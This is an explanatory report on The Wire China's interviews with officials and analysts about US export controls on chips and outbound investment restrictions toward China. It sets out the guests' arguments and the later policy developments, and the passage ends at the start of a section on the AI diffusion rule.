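# The Wire China's interviews on US-China technology policy

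## The magazine, its interviews and the people it interviews

The Wire China is a weekly digital magazine about China's economic rise and its effects abroad. David Barboza launched it in April 2020. He had covered Chinese business for The New York Times from 2004 to 2016 and won Pulitzer Prizes for that work. Each issue includes a question-and-answer interview, and since 2022 a number of these have dealt with technology: which computer chips American companies may sell to Chinese ones, whether American investors may put money into Chinese technology firms, and how far the two countries' industries should separate. Several of the guests wrote or administered these American rules, so their answers are better evidence of what they intended than of whether the rules worked.

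The magazine is owned by The Wire Digital, a venture-backed New York company that Barboza founded with Lynn Zhang, an expert in corporate records. The company also owns WireScreen, a data service on Chinese companies and the people behind them. The plan combined news and data from early on. In *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting*, Barboza asked why newspapers throw away their reporters' notes and documents, and hoped that an archive of such material would deepen his journalists' stories and eventually help pay for them. Angel investors backed the idea, and he put in a large part of his own savings. The Wire China costs $25 a month or $249 a year and publishes 45 issues a year, each with an interview, a cover story of about 3,000 words, a news analysis, opinion columns and data graphics.

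### The policy that the guests discuss

For decades American policy towards China was called engagement, which meant building trade and diplomatic ties with the country, partly in the hope of changing it. In *Bob Davis on Broken Engagement*, Barboza (2025) interviewed Bob Davis, a former Wall Street Journal correspondent who conducts many of the magazine's interviews, about the policy's history. Engagement began under President Nixon as a security policy, an attempt to pull China away from the Soviet Union, and the CIA even coached Chinese officers in reading signals from Soviet missiles. Under Bill Clinton the focus moved to trade, in the belief that commerce would loosen China's economy and then its politics. Davis dates the end of engagement to 16 March 2020, when President Trump called Covid the "China virus". That date seems too exact, because Jake Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, who went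 on to shape President Biden's China policy, had already declared the era over in a 2019 article. Davis quoted that article to Sullivan in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*.

The policy that followed relies mainly on export controls, government rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods and technologies abroad. American controls cover "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military ones. The Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide* justifies applying them to China by citing "military-civil fusion", Beijing's strategy of blurring the lines between its defence industry, its universities and its private companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) put the bureau's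 staff at 500 and noted that a series of longtime officials had left in the past year. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, said it had about 175 enforcement agents in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*.

BIS keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. A listed company could still buy from suppliers in other countries, so the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule covers nearly all chips. Kevin Wolf, an export-control specialist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains in a remark included in CSET's *An Act of War* that every chip factory in the world uses at least some American tools, so American law reaches every chip.

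These rules push towards decoupling, the partial or full separation of the American and Chinese economies or technology industries. In *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, Bateman (2022) judged that partial technological separation was well under way by April 2022, and that Washington was more likely to do too much than too little.

The first Trump administration began the present series of measures in 2019, when it barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms-equipment maker, without a licence, according to *Balancing the Ledger* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It later applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei as well. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular companies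 or military users, but the new limits on AI chips covered the whole country, a change that Gregory Allen of CSIS described to The Wire China as a reversal of decades of policy. In August 2023 the White House issued an order on American investment in Chinese companies; *Outbound Investment Controls* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023) lists its targets as AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. BIS tightened the chip limits on 17 October 2023. The AI diffusion rule, which CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) dates to 13 January 2025, restricted chip exports to many other countries too. The second Trump administration declined to enforce it, though the law firm Miller Chevalier had found no formal repeal when it wrote *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). That administration has since both tightened and loosened controls. It restricted more AI chips in April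 2025. On 29 September, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, it published an "affiliates rule" to extend the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China the H200, which earlier rules had barred.

### How the interviews work

The published text is an edited transcript. The magazine calls some of the interviews "lightly edited", and the one with Estevez "condensed and edited", but does not mark where the cuts fall. A short introduction presents the guest. One box gives age, birthplace and post, and another, headed "Miscellanea", lists personal tastes. (Sullivan and the financial journalist Sebastian Mallaby both chose Patrick McGee's book *Apple in China*.)

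Interviewers use square brackets to spell out acronyms and sometimes to add information. When Estevez played down what the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had done with Huawei's chips, the interviewer added that, according to some reports, DeepSeek had trained its model on restricted Nvidia chips. In the Sullivan interview, the interviewer used a bracket to add news from after the conversation that Trump had postponed an arms sale to Taiwan. The magazine sometimes prints an interviewer's error along with the guest's correction. Davis told Sullivan that Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan answered that they reached the agreement a year later, in Peru, after spending that year negotiating it.

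Davis, who covered relations between the two countries for The Wall Street Journal from the 1990s, runs a separate interview series called "Rules of Engagement". He started it in 2022 to ask current and former American officials what their policies got right and wrong. Charlene Barshefsky, who negotiated trade for Clinton, was an early guest. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, followed that June in The Wire China's *Matthew Pottinger on Flipping the U.S.-China Paradigm on Its Head* (2022). The series was still running when Davis (2023) interviewed the former defence secretary in *Robert Gates on the Military's Relationship with China*. The tone is close to oral history. Pottinger, for example, talks about his years as a reporter in China and as a Marine well before he discusses export controls. Davis discloses in the introduction that he and Pottinger once worked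 for the same newspaper.

The magazine's staff writers focus more on current news. Noah Berman asked Estevez about the H200 and bills then before Congress, and Eliot Chen interviewed Allen within two months of the October 2023 rules. Both writers used to work at think tanks that employ some of the magazine's interviewees. Berman was at the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow, and Chen was at CSIS, where Allen works. Freelancers can also propose interviews, so the selection doesn't reflect only one editor's taste.

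On 14 March 2025 the magazine published *Broken Engagement*, an e-book of 26 interviews that Davis conducted between 2022 and 2024. Andrew Peaple, the magazine's news editor, edited them. The guests served in, or fought with, every administration from George H. W. Bush's to Biden's. They include the trade negotiator Robert Lighthizer, the former Treasury secretary Robert Rubin and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, and, on the right, Mike Pompeo and Steve Bannon. The interviews in the book predate the H200 decision. Davis has continued to interview people for the magazine, including Sullivan and David Feith, a former official in both Trump administrations, in 2026.

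Most of the book's early reception came from people with some tie to it. The press release from The Wire China (2025) quotes the author Evan Osnos, who called it "a genuine marvel". Barboza's interview with Davis ran in China Books Review, a sister publication which Barboza co-publishes. The sharpest comment came from Kaiser Kuo, host of the China podcast Sinica, who counts the magazine's staff as friends. In *Transcript*, Kuo (2025) told his listeners that some of the interviews "made me want to set my hair on fire", though he found the collection as a whole "fantastically edifying". He asked Davis whether engagement had been doomed from the start. Davis thought not, and cited the early security partnership as an example that had served the United States well.

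### Who gets asked

Nine identifiable interviews deal mainly or substantially with technology. *Derek Scissors on the Case for Partial Decoupling* (O'Brien, 2022) is the earliest. The others include *Mike Gallagher on Connecting the China Dots for Congress* (The Wire China, 2023), *Gregory Allen on the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry* (The Wire China, 2023) and, from the middle of 2025, *Kyle Chan on What We Need to Know About China's Industrial Policy* (The Wire China, 2025). Four are from 2026, including *Trump 1.0 vs Trump 2.0 and China* (Sullivan, Estevez, Feith, 2026) and *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (The Wire China, 2026).

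| Guest | Office or post | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Scissors | Senior fellow, American Enterprise Institute; member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | 6 March 2022 | Partial decoupling |
| Matt Pottinger | Former deputy national security adviser (Trump) | 26 June 2022 | The break with engagement; Huawei |
| Mike Gallagher | Republican congressman; chairman of the House Select Committee on China | 29 January 2023 | The committee's aims; selective decoupling |
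| Gregory Allen | Director of the AI centre at CSIS | 10 December 2023 | The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 |
| Kyle Chan | Postdoctoral researcher, Princeton University | 1 June 2025 | Chinese industrial policy; export controls |
| Jake Sullivan | Former national security adviser (Biden) | Early 2026 | Biden's technology strategy; the H200 |
| David Feith | Former State Department and National Security Council official (Trump) | Early 2026 | Trump's two terms compared; chips and investment |
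| Sebastian Mallaby | Senior fellow, Council on Foreign Relations | 10 May 2026 | Chip controls and AI safety talks |
| Alan Estevez | Former head of BIS (Biden) | 21 June 2026 | The purpose and enforcement of chip controls |

The two approximate dates are based on events mentioned in the interviews. Feith's interview came after 22 January 2026, when the sale of TikTok's American business closed, and Sullivan's came shortly before a trip to China that Trump had planned for 31 March.

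Four of the nine guests are former officials, two from each party's administrations, and all four worked on technology policy towards China. Three more work at Washington think tanks or similar institutions. Gallagher was the only one in elected office. All nine are men, although Davis's wider series includes interviews with Barshefsky and Pelosi. Mallaby comes closest to opposing the chip controls. He thinks they have failed, but he would drop them only in exchange for something from Beijing.

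The nine interviewees include no serving Chinese officials, no engineers or executives from American or Chinese chip companies, and no one from the Dutch or Japanese governments, whose cooperation the controls require. Readers get these groups' views second-hand. Berman put the semiconductor industry's arguments to Estevez as questions, and Estevez had the last word on them. Mallaby told The Wire China about some 30 conversations on AI during eight days in China, but said they were not an exhaustive survey. Campbell told Davis that old friends in China will still talk to him about sport or their grandchildren but are too afraid to discuss policy, which helps explain why candid Chinese voices are hard to find. Campbell was a serving White House official when Davis interviewed him for The Wire China's *A Tentative Re-engagement* (2023), so the magazine can get officials to talk while they are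 in office, at least on the American side.

These observations apply only to nine interviews. If every issue since April 2020 has carried one, the magazine has published roughly 300, and the others may well include a Chinese official or a chip engineer. Its reported articles also draw on a wider range of people. One article, on how the export controls came about and then broke down, cites interviews with more than two dozen current and former American officials.

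The magazine's owner has a commercial interest in the subject. The Wire China's notice for *Broken Engagement* carries an advertisement for a tool that helps companies comply with American export rules by checking the Entity List and flagging risks in who owns and controls a Chinese firm. WireScreen's business is ownership data, which stricter rules make more valuable. The affiliates rule is the clearest example, because exporters must know who owns a customer to obey it. This interest alone does not show bias in the choice of guests, and the interviews offer some evidence against it. Estevez explained at length why he had decided against an affiliates rule, and Mallaby was willing to trade away the chip controls.

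The paywall limits how many people can check any of this. It covers most of the magazine's content, apart from a free weekly newsletter and the occasional open article, so non-subscribers often read the interviews in copies published elsewhere. The Hudson Institute, the think tank where Feith is a senior fellow, republished his. China Books Review reprinted Barboza's conversation with Davis, and a user of the blogging site Note posted the opening of Gallagher's. These copies suggest that the interviews circulate among people who already follow China policy, though two of the three republishers had their own reasons to promote them. The guests also have other ways to reach lawmakers. On 11 June 2026, Feith argued for export controls in person before the Senate Banking Committee (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, 2026).

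## The hawks' case for restricting capital as well as technology

Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, told Davis in June 2022 that American policy had rested for a quarter of a century on the hope that trade would liberalise China. As a young Reuters reporter in Beijing, he covered the talks on China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) and expected reform to follow. He later reported on local officials who forced farmers off their land and on the cover-up of the SARS epidemic, and he came to blame the one-party system itself.

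Pottinger also thinks the Communist Party's aims are hostile. He says Beijing spent those 25 years working to subvert American power, first inside China, then in its region and then worldwide, and that Xi's speeches to the party's Central Committee show how global the ambition is. His best concrete example is from 2018 and 2019, when he proposed that the two governments cooperate on preventing pandemics. He asked China to start by sharing about a dozen samples of new flu strains, as its membership of the World Health Organization required. He says Beijing refused and tried to trade the samples for concessions on unrelated matters such as the South China Sea. He concluded that a Leninist state will never set its disputes aside to work on a common problem. One refusal is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and Davis told Barboza that George W. Bush and Hu Jintao worked together in the financial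 crisis of 2008 and 2009 and helped keep a recession from becoming a depression.

Pottinger concludes that the United States must constrain China while living alongside it. He compares China to a great white shark, which nobody can turn into a dolphin "by treating it sweetly". He says nobody has to kill the shark, but coexistence needs "damn good barriers and fences", which he wants around both technology and capital. According to Foreign Affairs, he later went further, arguing before the 2024 election that Washington should set out a clear, even radical, goal for the kind of China it wants to see. That argument is in tension with his complaint that engagement was an attempt at "the remaking of China".

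### Huawei

Pottinger's main example of a barrier that worked is the campaign to keep Huawei out of other countries' 5G mobile networks. American officials told British officials they had evidence that the company was not a trustworthy supplier. Britain still would not exclude Huawei, which Pottinger attributes largely to the steep discount it was offering British Telecom. The US government then used the foreign direct product rule to cut off Huawei's supply of chips, including those made abroad, and the company could no longer make enough 5G equipment for all its markets. Britain barred it from 5G contracts and eventually had its 4G equipment removed as well. Pottinger says other countries imposed similar bans, starting with Australia and followed by Japan, India and much of western Europe.

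In his essay on the series, Davis attributes Britain's change of mind to the world lobbying tour by Pottinger and Mike Pompeo, Trump's secretary of state. Pottinger credits the chip rule instead. His account is more believable because it gives his own diplomacy less credit, though he also served in the administration that wrote the rule.

Pottinger said the success did not last. By June 2022, he said, Huawei had got around the controls by setting up another company under a different name, and the Commerce Department hadn't bothered to keep up. The 2025 affiliates rule addressed cases where the listed company still owns the new one. If Pottinger is right, the chip rule works only as long as officials keep tracking down new companies set up to evade it.

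He said the aim was to stop Huawei from dominating the world's information technology, not to destroy the company. He argued that China had started the separation by leaving foreign makers only a small share of its telecoms market. He therefore called Xi and the Communist Party the "real protagonist" of technology decoupling and said the United States was "merely catching up".

The closed telecoms market supports his argument, but the Huawei case is evidence against it. The chip rule could hurt Huawei only because the company still relied on chips made with American technology, so China had not decoupled in chips. Davis dates the American effort to cut China off from advanced technology to the end of the Obama administration, when Washington blocked Chinese firms from buying American chip makers. Beijing has built more barriers since, and each government is now plainly reacting to the other.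 Caixin's *China Arms Itself With New Legal Tools to Scruntinize Overseas Investment* (2026) describes rules, due to take effect in July 2026, that let Chinese authorities scrutinise overseas deals, restrict technology transfers and counter foreign sanctions.

### Shares in Chinese military companies

Pottinger knew American investment in China from the investors' side. After the Marines, he founded a firm that investigated Chinese companies for American funds, and the New York Stock Exchange later delisted one of those companies. A hedge fund then hired him.

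Pottinger complained to Davis about Biden's handling of an investment blacklist. In his last months in office, Trump signed two orders to stop Americans from investing in companies that help to modernise China's military, and his Treasury told investors they had a year to sell what they held. Biden wrote a new order that kept the blacklist but moved it from the Pentagon to the Treasury. Pottinger said the Treasury was unwilling to add many names or enforce the ban as strictly as before. Days before the interview, he said, it had told investors who already owned such shares that they didn't have to sell. "What a bunch of wusses," he said. He thought the legal tools were adequate but that Biden's officials lacked the will to use them.

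A ban on holding shares cuts off less money than Pottinger suggests when he talks of stopping "the flow of American capital." When an American buys an existing share on a stock exchange, the money goes to the previous owner. The company benefits only if the extra demand makes it cheaper to sell new shares or borrow.

Mike Gallagher, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, told The Wire China in January 2023 that Americans' savings should not depend on "the success of genocide or PLA military modernization" (the PLA is China's military). This argument applies to profiting from companies involved in either, as well as to funding them, so it also covers existing shares, which investors can buy without giving the company money.

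He was much less sure about the remedy, and listed several:

- a "reverse CFIUS", which would screen American investment abroad as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) screens foreign investment at home;
- a ban on Chinese investments by university endowments, local pension funds and other bodies with tax advantages;
- a single list, merged from the government's many, that the Commerce and Treasury departments would actually enforce.

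Gallagher's aims for the committee were broader. He wanted it to show Congress and the public, with Democratic support, that separate incidents formed one pattern of Chinese aggression. He also wanted it to strengthen deterrence, above all by clearing a backlog of $18 billion to $19 billion in arms for Taiwan. On technology, he wanted a ban or forced sale of TikTok, and he praised Biden's recent chip controls. He called his approach "selective decoupling", under which the United States would make more of its own chips and would not depend on China for drug ingredients or for the propellants and explosives in its weapons. He had no objection to selling soybeans or buying textiles. He admitted that it was hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable trade, and he expected the committee to need two years to draft a framework.

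According to Morgan Lewis' *Outbound Regulation Is Inbound* (2024), the committee reported in 2024 that major American financial institutions had provided more than $6.5 billion to Chinese companies believed to be aiding the military or human rights abuses.

Gallagher's agreement with Pottinger is not independent support for the case. The two had the same specialty in the Marines, and Gallagher took over Pottinger's team in Iraq in 2008. During Gallagher's first two years in Congress, they had monthly breakfasts that he called "Matt Pottinger master's degree school".

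### The outbound investment restrictions

The blacklist covers the shares of named companies. The outbound investment restrictions that followed cover any Chinese company that does certain kinds of work, whether or not it is on a list, and they apply to deals such as buying a stake, forming a joint venture or building a plant. They also have a different purpose, because the Treasury was worried about what comes with American money. Morgan Lewis lists the Treasury's examples as help with management, access to talent networks, prestige and access to markets.

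The Treasury issued the final rule under Biden's August 2023 order on 28 October 2024, and the rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some investments. For others, investors only have to notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. Unlike Gallagher's reverse CFIUS, the rule does not have officials review deals one by one.

| Sector | Americans may not invest in companies that | Americans must report investments in companies that |
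|---|---|---|
| Chips | make chip-design software or chip-making equipment, design the most powerful chips, or manufacture advanced ones (for logic chips, 16/14 nanometres or finer) | design, make or package other chips |
| Quantum computing | develop quantum computers or make their critical components | (no reporting category) |
| AI | develop systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or train systems with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences) | train other systems with more than 10²³ operations, or develop systems for uses such as cybersecurity and robot control |

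According to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the department received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months. This small number could mean that the rule deters investors, that few wanted such deals anyway, or that some aren't reporting them. The Treasury says it has been monitoring potentially prohibited investments and unreported ones.

On 18 December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains that the programme had previously rested on a presidential order under emergency powers. A president could therefore have ended it alone. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors covered, and extended the restrictions to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It lapses after seven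 years unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026). The law firm Skadden expected the new sectors to make little difference because other rules already limited American investment in China's core defence industries (*US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026).

The bigger change may come from the regulations the act requires. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal also adds biotechnology to the sectors covered. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that had mostly been relaxed about technology controls. The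 proposal is open for comment until 7 December 2026, and the 2024 rule stays in force until the Treasury finishes its replacement, which is due by 13 March 2027.

For private deals, the newer rules go further than Pottinger's complaint of 2022. He wanted the Treasury to add names to a blacklist, and these rules cover companies that no official has named. He has got much less on shares. Wiseman and Tang reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that the proposal would exclude stock purchases. Restricting those purchases is still left to the blacklist. The 2024 rule expands the blacklist's role only slightly, by banning investment in a blacklisted company that also does work the rule covers, even where the investment would otherwise only have had to be reported.

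The part of the COINS Act closest to Pottinger's demand lets the president sanction foreign persons tied to China's defence or surveillance technology sector, according to Hogan Lovells' *New Outbound Investment Legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. But the president doesn't have to use that power, and Pottinger was complaining about powers going unused.

### Did engagement fail?

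Pottinger's case starts from the claim that engagement failed. Robert Gates, defence secretary under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, isn't sure it did. He told Davis that Americans had made a huge mistake in believing that a richer China would become a freer one, but added that the belief "may not have been wrong". Entrepreneurs such as Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had become powerful, and Xi took office convinced that the party was losing control. Chinese leaders dread the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, whose party lost power and whose country collapsed. Xi's crackdown would then be a sign that commerce had been loosening the party's grip. When Davis suggested that engagement had been working, Gates saw merit in the idea but said, "I can argue both sides". Davis told Barboza that no other interviewee had raised it.

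The theory is hard to test, because both the loosening and the crackdown count as signs of success. It also doesn't show that the policy worked, since a China that stamped out liberalisation has still not liberalised. But it does weaken the shark comparison, because if the party came close to losing control, China's conduct depends on who wins its internal struggles and is less fixed than Pottinger allows.

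Charlene Barshefsky, who negotiated China's entry into the WTO, defended engagement in the first interview of the series, *Charlene Barshefsky on Why Engagement with China is More Important Than Ever*. Most of it is behind the paywall, but Davis quotes her as saying that the fundamental goal was to move China's reforms "toward market-based economics", a narrower aim than the one Pottinger attacks. In office she had promised somewhat more. In *USTR Barshefsky Briefing on China Trade Relations* she called the deal "an economic no-brainer" and said it could have "important spillover effects", beginning with greater economic freedom for consumers and workers. In January 2024 she told the website China-US Focus that China's membership had on balance been very positive for China and the world economy. Pottinger could accept that and still object, because he is concerned with what China's growth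 has done to American power.

Other veterans of the period judge engagement by what it got from Beijing. Robert Zoellick, a senior official under both Presidents Bush, told Davis that once the two countries had repaired relations after the Tiananmen massacre, China ended its nuclear and missile proliferation and did not block UN support for the Gulf War. Larry Summers, Clinton's Treasury secretary, said that keeping China out of the WTO would have won no commitments and would have worsened the security relationship. Both men are defending their own records, but they address what the United States would have gained by refusing to engage, a question Pottinger mostly leaves aside.

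In The Wire China's *Robert Zoellick on Accepting China as It Is* (2022), Zoellick traced some of today's American hostility toward China to a missionary impulse. People who set out to convert a country, he said, turn against it when it refuses. Pottinger's path from hope to disillusion fits that description fairly well. Both men now say that Americans should stop expecting to change China, but they draw opposite policy conclusions.

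Pottinger makes the stronger case on whether engagement changed China's politics, but he hasn't shown that the alternative would have served the United States better. Davis ends up between the two camps. He agrees with Pottinger that 2020 was the breaking point, but a few lines after sounding "the death knell" in his essay, he describes engagement as "in retreat" rather than dead. He doesn't see China as "a shark to be caged", and would engage where possible and push back where necessary. He had expected his guests to split by party, but the divide fell around 2016, and those who served later were far more disillusioned. That may reflect Xi as much as anyone's judgement, since the earlier officials had dealt with a different Chinese leadership.

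Gates served before that line, and his views have moved towards those of the later group. He told Davis that a prosperous China under Xi is not in America's interest. But he called any attempt to hobble its economy "a fool's errand", except in narrow areas where technology could give China a military advantage. Trade between the United States and the Soviet Union came to $2 billion in 1986, he said, while American trade with China in 2022 was worth about $690 billion by the official count. He preferred Jake Sullivan's approach of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies.

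## The Biden officials' case for narrow controls and AI chip diplomacy

Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that he took office believing that China was determined to overtake the United States as the world's leading power, and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other however the contest went. Pottinger believes much the same, but he wants to restrict capital as well as technology, while Sullivan would restrict only "exquisite high-end technologies with national security applications". Sullivan said the administration did not want to decouple the two economies or deprive China of commercial technology. The restrictions were mainly on chips, and blocked high-end manufacturing tools and the processors used to train the most advanced AI models. Chinese buyers could still get many American chips for games and electronics.

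### A small yard and a large lead

Davis pointed out an apparent contradiction. In September 2022 Sullivan had said that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, and a month later he was talking about a small yard. Sullivan answered, in effect, that the controls should cover few technologies but preserve a large lead in each. He wanted to keep China more than one generation behind in those technologies. Before the release of ChatGPT, he was already convinced that AI would transform "basically everything" and that an advantage in it depended on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

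That resolves the contradiction in theory. But if AI is going to transform everything, the chips that train it matter as much to ordinary business as to weapons, and a short list of controls can hold back a large part of an economy. Maintaining a large lead also takes constant work. The administration tightened its chip limits in 2023 and, a week before leaving office, issued limits on sales to many other countries, though the controls still covered the same few technologies.

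Sullivan also denied that this was a "Cold War-style" policy of selling China no technology at all. In Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025), the scholar Jennifer Lind recalled that she at first thought the Biden controls sounded "so similar" to the Cold War regime. She immediately consulted Michael Mastanduno, who had written a book on CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies coordinated those earlier controls. Sullivan's contrast is too sharp, because CoCom also used lists of restricted goods and never stopped all trade. The volume of other trade, which Gates pointed to, is a better contrast.

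When Davis asked Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia chief, in July 2023 whether the administration was trying to hobble China, Campbell replied that 2022 had been a record year for trade between the two countries. He distinguished "a narrow derisking" from "a broad decoupling". The trade figures show that no broad decoupling had happened, but not whether the controls were hobbling the one industry they targeted.

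### Buying time for the military

Estevez, a career defence official before he ran BIS, gave The Wire China a more military account. He expects AI to drive future operations through autonomy, faster command and control, and faster logistics. The Pentagon's aim, which it used to call "technological overmatch", was to make sure American forces never entered a fair fight. He said access to the best chips is essentially the same kind of advantage as a better radar.

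Estevez never expected the controls to last, because China has good engineers and plenty of money, and some of its attempts to get around them will succeed. Gina Raimondo, his boss as commerce secretary, had called trying to hold China back a "fool's errand." Estevez took her to mean that the controls have a time limit. They slow China down while American companies move ahead, and are wasted if those companies stand still. He and his colleagues expected only as big a gap in AI as they could sustain, not a huge one. In October 2026, Sullivan put the gap at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

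Estevez would end a control once China can produce something as good, but this test depends on what the Chinese product has to match. If it has to match the best American chips, the controls could stay for as long as the United States leads. If it only has to match the performance limit written into the rule, a control could become pointless while China is still well behind. The interviewer, Noah Berman, raised this second possibility when he asked whether some controls were now restricting things that China could already build. Estevez answered that China had not reached parity in advanced chips, and "definitely not on the equipment", while noting that he no longer saw the information he had in office. His answer was about the best products and leaves open whether BIS should be raising its older limits.

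### The checklist and the subsidiaries rule

Estevez said that before a major new control, his team asked what they were trying to achieve, whether the control was likely to achieve it "or are we kidding ourselves", whether they could enforce it, what it would do to industry, whether they needed allies, and how the adversary was likely to retaliate. The chip controls were meant to slow the development of AI for military use in China.

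He considered but rejected automatically adding the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies to the Entity List, as the Trump administration's affiliates rule later set out to do. He saw some logic in the idea, reasoning that if part of a tree is rotten, the rest probably is too. He did not go through the checklist's six questions with Berman for this measure, but his reasons for rejecting it cover most of them.

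| Question | Automatic listing of subsidiaries |
|---|---|
| Aim | To keep American technology from companies that an untrustworthy parent owns |
| Likely effect | Closes an easy way round the list, but also blocks subsidiaries that pose no security risk |
| Enforceability | Exporters have to trace who owns each customer, which Estevez said was hard even for the government |
| Cost to industry | American companies lose harmless sales, and the lost revenue may itself damage national security |
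| Allies | Their markets also suffer from the loss of harmless sales |
| Retaliation | Estevez did not give this as a reason |

He preferred to have BIS investigate the subsidiaries itself and list the ones it wanted. This fits his view that the Entity List is only for keeping American technology from companies the government doesn't trust, since officials have to judge trust company by company. He did not expect a listing to change a company's behaviour or put it out of business.

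The weakness of this approach is that it takes a lot of work. Pottinger complained that, in Huawei's case, the Commerce Department had not kept up with new companies under new names, and Estevez himself says that BIS has since lost many capable people. An automatic rule shifts some of the work from the bureau to exporters.

He left out the question that turned out to matter most. Beijing greatly expanded its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, right after Washington announced the affiliates rule in September 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

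### Bargaining with allies over chipmaking tools

The Biden administration needed allies most for its controls on chipmaking tools, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the most important ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. The first Trump administration got sales of these machines to China stopped, and Sullivan credits it with pioneering this kind of "choke point" restriction. Biden's officials then had to negotiate over a wider range of equipment.

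Estevez traveled often to negotiate with other governments. He weighed each demand against everything else the United States wanted from the same government, and asked himself, "How hard can I push now without breaking something else?" Japan, for example, hosts the US Seventh Fleet, as Berman noted. Estevez also had a threat in reserve, because everyone he negotiated with knew that Washington could invoke the foreign direct product rule against their companies. Some governments preferred that Washington do so for certain items, because they could then blame the Americans for the lost sales.

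Berman suggested that the resulting rules were harsher on American companies than on foreign ones. Estevez disagreed, saying the talks had achieved "close to parity". The talks had achieved less on servicing, since American companies may not service machines in China, while Dutch and Japanese controls allow it. Estevez thought it mattered more to stop major repairs than routine maintenance, which the Chinese can do themselves. He said "we" had put controls on major repairs, but when Berman asked who "we" was, he answered only "the collective people working on export controls". His answer leaves it unclear what the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to.

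The Match Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would close this gap by compelling allies to act. It covers support for machines China already has, as well as sales of immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography systems, the generation before EUV. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). After that, the foreign direct product rule would apply to their companies' equipment.

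Estevez is "not a big fan" of the bill. He thinks a blanket rule takes away the ability to negotiate, and that "slamming" allies may not get the best result from them. A supporter could reply that a 150-day deadline is a more credible bargaining tool than a threat that officials hold back for years. Estevez's own talks relied on the same American power, so he objects only to using it on everyone at once and on a timetable set by Congress.

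The reaction since Estevez's June 2026 interview mostly bears out his warning about harm to relations with allies. Dutch ministers had by then travelled to Washington twice in a short period over the MATCH Act, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed", The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026) reported. An allied minister saying this in the Chinese capital is a good example of the rift Estevez feared. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress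 to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch also have money at stake. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's net sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill could cut the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. These figures and the bill's status come from a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. As of 5 December 2026, the bill had not passed, but its backers were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act and win a final vote before the holiday recess. The White House has told European officials that the bill is Congress's own initiative. Senator Pete Ricketts, who is leading the effort, says China must be denied advanced equipment to stop it from building its own chip industry. Estevez shares that goal, and the dispute is over whether the extra restrictions are worth the damage to the alliances that make the existing ones work.

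### The diffusion rule and the Gulf

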